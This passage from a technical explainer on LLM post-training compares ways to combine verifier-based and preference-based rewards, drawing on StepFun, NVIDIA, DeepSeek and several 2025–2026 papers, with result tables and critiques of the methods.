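The probability reward brought no improvement on proofs and made Llama worse on Alpaca. Averaging the probability over tokens avoided that failure, but no version beat ordinary fine-tuning. The log-probability reward matched ordinary fine-tuning because the models almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and the training became little more than imitation. On mathematics questions with short answers, the models kept reasoning, and the log-probability reward worked about as well as marking answers right or wrong, as long as the model always gave its most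 likely answer.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't know why reasoning failed to help with long answers. At the start, shorter reasoning was correlated with higher rewards, which explains the initial drop in length but not why the models never recovered. Penalising short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse. Another group had beaten ordinary fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, but trained for roughly ten times as long, so more computing might help.

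This kind of reward has a basic problem with subjective requests that more training wouldn't solve. It depends only on the reasoning and the reference answer, not on the answer the model would actually give. If the reference suggests a text message about the $300, reasoning that leads to an equally good phone call will tend to lose reward. Perplexity has the same limitation, since it measures how well a model predicts one acceptable answer, not whether anyone would prefer what the model writes.

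## How are the two kinds of reward combined in one training run?

Verifiers, reward models and rubrics suit different requests, so developers often train one policy model with several of them. They have to decide which prompts get which reward and keep one reward from dominating the others. Some developers use both kinds of reward in the same run, while others train on one kind at a time or train separate models and combine them afterwards.

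### A two-branch reward

For example, the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a reward system with one branch for prompts that have a known answer and another for prompts that don't. STEP3-VL-10B is an open-weight model from the Chinese company StepFun that has 10 billion parameters and works with text and images.

The first branch checks responses in two ways. When the task is to point at an object or draw a box around it, a program measures the point's distance from the correct position or the box's overlap with the correct box. For other questions, the language model GPT-OSS-120B compares the response with the recorded answer. It can recognise equivalent formulas that are written differently, and it penalises responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

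In the second branch, a generative reward model scores each response against one from a stronger model. Penalties then lower the reward for responses that are in the wrong language, mix languages or sound too certain. A made-up reference or link reduces the whole reward to zero. This branch therefore also checks some facts in responses to open-ended requests, such as whether a link exists.

StepFun built the two sets of prompts separately instead of splitting one pool. For the checkable set, GPT-OSS-120B verified each prompt four times independently, and StepFun kept only the prompts on which all four checks agreed. It then had a model attempt each remaining prompt 24 times and dropped those the model always or never solved. For the other set, StepFun drew on public collections of arena votes and its own instructions. It kept only the uncheckable prompts but doesn't explain how it identified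 them.

The same model runs the four filtering passes and grades answers during training, which makes the filter a weaker safeguard. If the model consistently misjudges one type of question, those questions can pass the filter and then receive wrong rewards. Building the two sets separately can also leave out requests that fit neither, such as a request to explain opportunity cost.

| Stage | Reward | Iterations | Prompts per iteration | Responses per prompt | Responses in total |
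|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Verifiers | 600 | 512 | 16 | 4.9 million |
| Human preferences | Generative reward model and penalties | 300 | 512 | 8 | 1.2 million |
| Combining several attempts | Verifiers | 500 | 64 | 16 | 0.5 million |

The preference branch therefore scored just under a fifth of the responses. The two branches never contributed to the same update, so StepFun didn't need to put their scores on one scale. With separate stages, though, later training can undo what the model learned earlier.

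### When one reward has a wider range

A developer who mixes both kinds of prompt in one batch needs comparable scores. Suppose the policy model writes four answers to a mathematics question and four poems. The verifier gives the answers 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a reward model gives the poems 5, 2, −1 and −6. Subtracting each group's mean leaves 0.5 or −0.5 for the answers, but the poems' scores stay the same because their mean is already zero. The average poem then has seven times as much influence on the model's update as the average answer, even though the developer never chose that weighting.

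The usual form of group relative policy optimisation fixes this by dividing by each group's standard deviation. The answers get 1 or −1, and the poems get about 1.2, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.5. But poems that scored 0.05, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.06 would get the same values. Such small differences may be noise, and the division gives them as much weight as large ones.

The balance can also shift during training. A mathematics question gives no signal if all its answers are right or all are wrong, whereas a scalar reward model rarely gives two poems the same score. If a batch is split evenly between the two and half the mathematics questions give no signal, mathematics supplies only a third of the useful prompts. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had to skip about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch, so they used 100,000 mathematics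 prompts and 50,000 chat prompts.

They avoided the problem of scale by turning all rewards into preference pairs. For mathematics, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat, they paired the response that a scalar reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy model on pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step. Its loss is

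loss = −log σ(β × (change in log P(preferred response) − change in log P(rejected response)))

where σ is the logistic function, each change is measured from a reference model, and β sets how strongly the changes count. The loss depends on which response won but not on the size of the reward gap, so a wide range of scores gives chat no advantage.

### What NVIDIA and DeepSeek do

NVIDIA has moved towards training on all tasks together. It groups prompts into environments, each with its own tasks and way of scoring them. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained on many environments at once but kept RLHF as a separate stage. The overview *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on the environments simultaneously was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier approach of training in successive stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) covers 21 environments, including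 chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. Training on a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also describes a single stage covering tasks that range from mathematics to chat.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes joint training with verifiers and human-preference rewards. Each response goes to the verifier or reward model assigned to its environment. The people who assembled the environments already sorted the prompts, so the training run doesn't need a classifier. However, a mathematics question in a chat dataset would go to the reward model rather than a verifier.

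After this joint run, NVIDIA makes copies of the larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, and trains each copy further on one area. The copy for chat, called the alignment teacher, learns mainly from a generative reward model. The reward model compares each response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B, much as Beam's reward model did with a reference answer, and averages the scores for separate rubric items.

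NVIDIA then combines the specialists through on-policy distillation. The model being trained, the student, writes a response, and the specialist for that type of prompt calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

signal = log P(token, specialist) − log P(token, student)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the signal is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. The units are the same whether the specialist learned from unit tests or from human preferences, so there is no need to convert test results and preference scores to a common scale.

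The mix of prompts still matters. NVIDIA found that scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, while chat and vision improved more slowly than reasoning and agent tasks. It therefore split the distillation into two stages. The alignment teacher handled 20% of prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second, when NVIDIA no longer used the reasoning and agent specialists. In each stage, NVIDIA also sent some prompts to a frozen copy of the student from the start of that stage.

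For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek entirely replaced its earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist models. It scores easily verified tasks with rules or test cases. For other tasks, it uses a generative reward model guided by rubrics instead of a scalar reward model. The policy model itself acts as this reward model, learning to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, diverse set of human labels. However, a model that judges its own responses may reward its own habits, much as GPT-5.1 favoured responses from OpenAI's models.

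| Model | What sorts the prompts | Reward for checkable prompts | Reward for other prompts | How the two combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* | GPT-OSS-120B confirms the checkable prompts; method for the others not stated | Distance and overlap measures, or GPT-OSS-120B with the answer | Generative reward model and penalties | Separate stages |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Not stated | Rules and test cases | Generative reward model with rubrics | Separate specialists, then distillation |
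| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Super) | The environment each prompt belongs to | Verifiers, including tests and language models with the answer | Reward model, generative for the alignment teacher | Joint run, then specialists and distillation |

DeepSeek says distillation largely avoided the loss of ability that mixed training often causes, while NVIDIA uses both methods. These are developers' judgments about very large systems in which many things changed at once. Smaller experiments show more clearly how the two kinds of training affect each other.

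### Mathematics and chat, separately and together

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two kinds of reward. The program Math-Verify checked answers to mathematics problems, and the scalar reward model Athene-RM-8B scored responses to chat prompts from WildChat. The team trained on each kind alone, on one and then the other in both orders, and on both together. They tested mathematics on MATH500 and AMC23, and chat on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o judged the responses.

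| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone lowered the MATH500 score by 12 points, and when it followed mathematics training, it pushed the score below its starting point. Mathematics training did no similar harm to chat performance, and when it followed chat training, it raised the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores by at least nine points each. The researchers suggest this is because both chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding prompts. Training on chat and mathematics together kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and did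 at least as well on chat as chat training alone.

In the last comparison, the chat-only model was trained repeatedly on 1,000 WildChat prompts, while the mixed run used 50,000, so the mixed run's better chat scores may come from more varied prompts instead of the mathematics. The run that started with mathematics used 100,000 chat prompts, which may also explain its high AlpacaEval score. The improvement from adding mathematics after chat is more convincing because the second stage contained no new chat data.

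The choice of when to stop training may also have affected the results. For each combined run, the researchers kept the version with the highest average of mathematics accuracy and length-adjusted chat reward. If the chat reward varied more than accuracy, it would have influenced that average more. Turning rewards into pairs prevents this problem in the training loss, but not when selecting the final model.

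Preference training after mathematics training doesn't have to ruin a model's mathematics. StepFun used the order that went so badly here, with verifiers first and preferences second, yet its final model scored 87.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, without combining several attempts. The last stage returned to verifiable tasks, which may have repaired some damage, and the generative reward model and its penalties may have done less harm than Athene.

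### Can one kind of reward model serve both?

A developer could also replace both the verifier and the scalar reward model with a generative reward model. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They trained it on either 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check easily or 3,000 whose answers it couldn't, and measured its average score on five mathematics competitions.

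| Source of the reward | Sees the correct answer | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Math-Verify, a program | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Generative reward model | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Generative reward model | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The generative reward model did best in every setting, even when it didn't see the correct answer. Several scores for the 2024 HMMT competition match exactly 7, 8 or 10 correct answers out of 30, which suggests they come from single attempts instead of the stated average of 16 attempts. Even with that competition excluded, the generative reward model produces a gain of 7.8 points on hard-to-check problems when it doesn't see the answer, compared with 1.1 for Skywork.

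The judge's advantage depends on its size and training. It had 32 billion parameters, almost 20 times as many as Qwen3-1.7B, the model it judged. It was trained on 18,774 of Qwen3-1.7B's attempts at problems, which GPT-OSS-120B had marked right or wrong. Judges trained on other models' attempts did slightly worse than the same 32-billion-parameter model with no judge training. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses, the average rose to 38.8, and extra training as a judge didn't help.

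For chat, the researchers had the same small model compare its own responses in pairs, without training it as a judge. This self-judging raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 43.9, about the same as Skywork's 43.0. On Arena-Hard, where the differences were larger, Athene raised the creative writing score from 6.9 to 15.8 but lowered the hard prompts score from 6.4 to 4.3. Self-judging raised both, to 14.7 for creative writing and 8.5 for hard prompts.

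Aggarwal and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and chat, though they call their method a unified recipe. Their results show that the same kind of judge can work for both, but not whether it would prevent chat training from damaging mathematical performance in a mixed run.

### Keeping the rewards apart inside one model

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one model a separate output layer for each objective. The layers share the rest of the network. During training, each preference pair goes to the output layer for its objective, and the combined loss is

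loss = sum over objectives of (weight × average loss on that objective's pairs)

Averaging within each objective prevents an objective from automatically having more influence because it has more pairs in a batch. Training also used equal weights and balanced sampling. When the model answers, it can use one output layer or average several, so a user can change the balance without retraining.

On mathematics problems, they trained for correct answers and for engaging explanations, with an LLM judge scoring engagement.

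| Training | Correct answers | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| DPO on all pairs together | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Average of separately trained models | 72.6% | 73.5% |
| Separate output layers, averaged | 72.5% | 87.3% |

Here the subjective objective improved a great deal and accuracy didn't fall. Results were less clear on tutoring conversations. The separate layers were 68.9% accurate, compared with 70.4% for ordinary DPO, and the two were almost equal on engagement.

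The method helped most on training pairs with conflicting objectives, where the more helpful response was the less honest one or the reverse. Ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. Using separate layers instead raised helpfulness to 0.61 and honesty to 0.35. These scores came from other reward models, so they don't prove that people would find the answers more honest.

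In a run with five objectives, all five improved, but only engagement improved much. Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and helpfulness rose from 0.647 to 0.653. Mathematics benefited more from a search while the model was answering. At each step, the model wrote several possible next steps, and a second model picked the one most likely to lead to a correct answer. This raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% but lowered engagement from 51.3% to 45.5%. When the same search started from the separately trained layers, accuracy was 80.0% and engagement was 85.5%.

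Averaging the weights of separately trained models made little difference for Shen and colleagues, but Aggarwal and colleagues found that it clearly beat joint training on two types of mathematics problem. One type had numerical answers, and the other had answers such as equations and matrices. The merged model averaged 33.2 across their tests. The jointly trained model averaged 29.9, which was lower than the 31.8 from training on the second type alone. All of these problems were checkable, so rewards can interfere with each other even when none of them is subjective.

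### When a prompt gets the wrong reward

A prompt with a checkable answer can still go to a verifier that can't check that answer. Math-Verify raised the competition average by 4.4 points when the problems suited it and by 0.5 when they didn't. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers were equations, matrices and similar objects. Its average score rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, but only to 16.3 with Math-Verify. With a small language model built for checking answers, the score fell from 13.3 to 9.5.

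That small verifier agreed with human labels on 83% of 168 difficult cases, while Math-Verify agreed on only 6%. The researchers had chosen cases where Math-Verify and a stronger model disagreed, so the 6% greatly understates its usual accuracy. But training with the small verifier produced a worse model than training with Math-Verify. A developer therefore needs to test a verifier in a short training run as well as on a fixed set of answers. On a dataset of mostly numerical answers, the choice of verifier hardly mattered, and models trained with the three verifiers averaged between 28.7 and 30.5.

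Scoring a checkable prompt with a reward model does less harm if the reward model is good. On easily checked problems, Skywork produced about half the gain that Math-Verify did, but on hard-to-check problems, Athene lowered the average from 35.2 to 29.8. Lanchantin and colleagues drew their chat prompts at random from WildChat, which contains some checkable requests, and used Athene to score them all. This may partly explain why chat training hurt math performance so much in their experiment.

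### Does mathematics training change how a model chats?

Mathematics training can change the tone, length and layout of responses without affecting a verifier's reward. Lanchantin and colleagues saw response length and accuracy collapse in some mathematics runs when they left the reference model in the DPO loss unchanged throughout training. Updating it regularly reduced the risk. In chat training, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

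Mathematics training also made the model much more certain of each next word, while chat training had a smaller effect. This may do no harm in arithmetic, but it could mean that users who ask for poems or gift ideas get much the same answer every time. The researchers didn't test for this.

None of this lowered the chat scores after mathematics training, but a single overall verdict from an LLM judge can miss changes that would bother users. In the tests of OLMo 3 described earlier, agreement with users' opinions rose far more during the stage with verifiable rewards than during preference training. StepFun penalizes mixing languages, and NVIDIA added training data on the same fault. This suggests that language mixing is also a problem in practice, though it doesn't show that mathematics training causes it.

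The frozen copy in NVIDIA's distillation offers some protection against drift. It produces no training signal while the student matches it, but when the student diverges, the signal pushes the student back toward the copy, whether the change was an improvement or a fault. The correction applies only on prompts sent to the copy.
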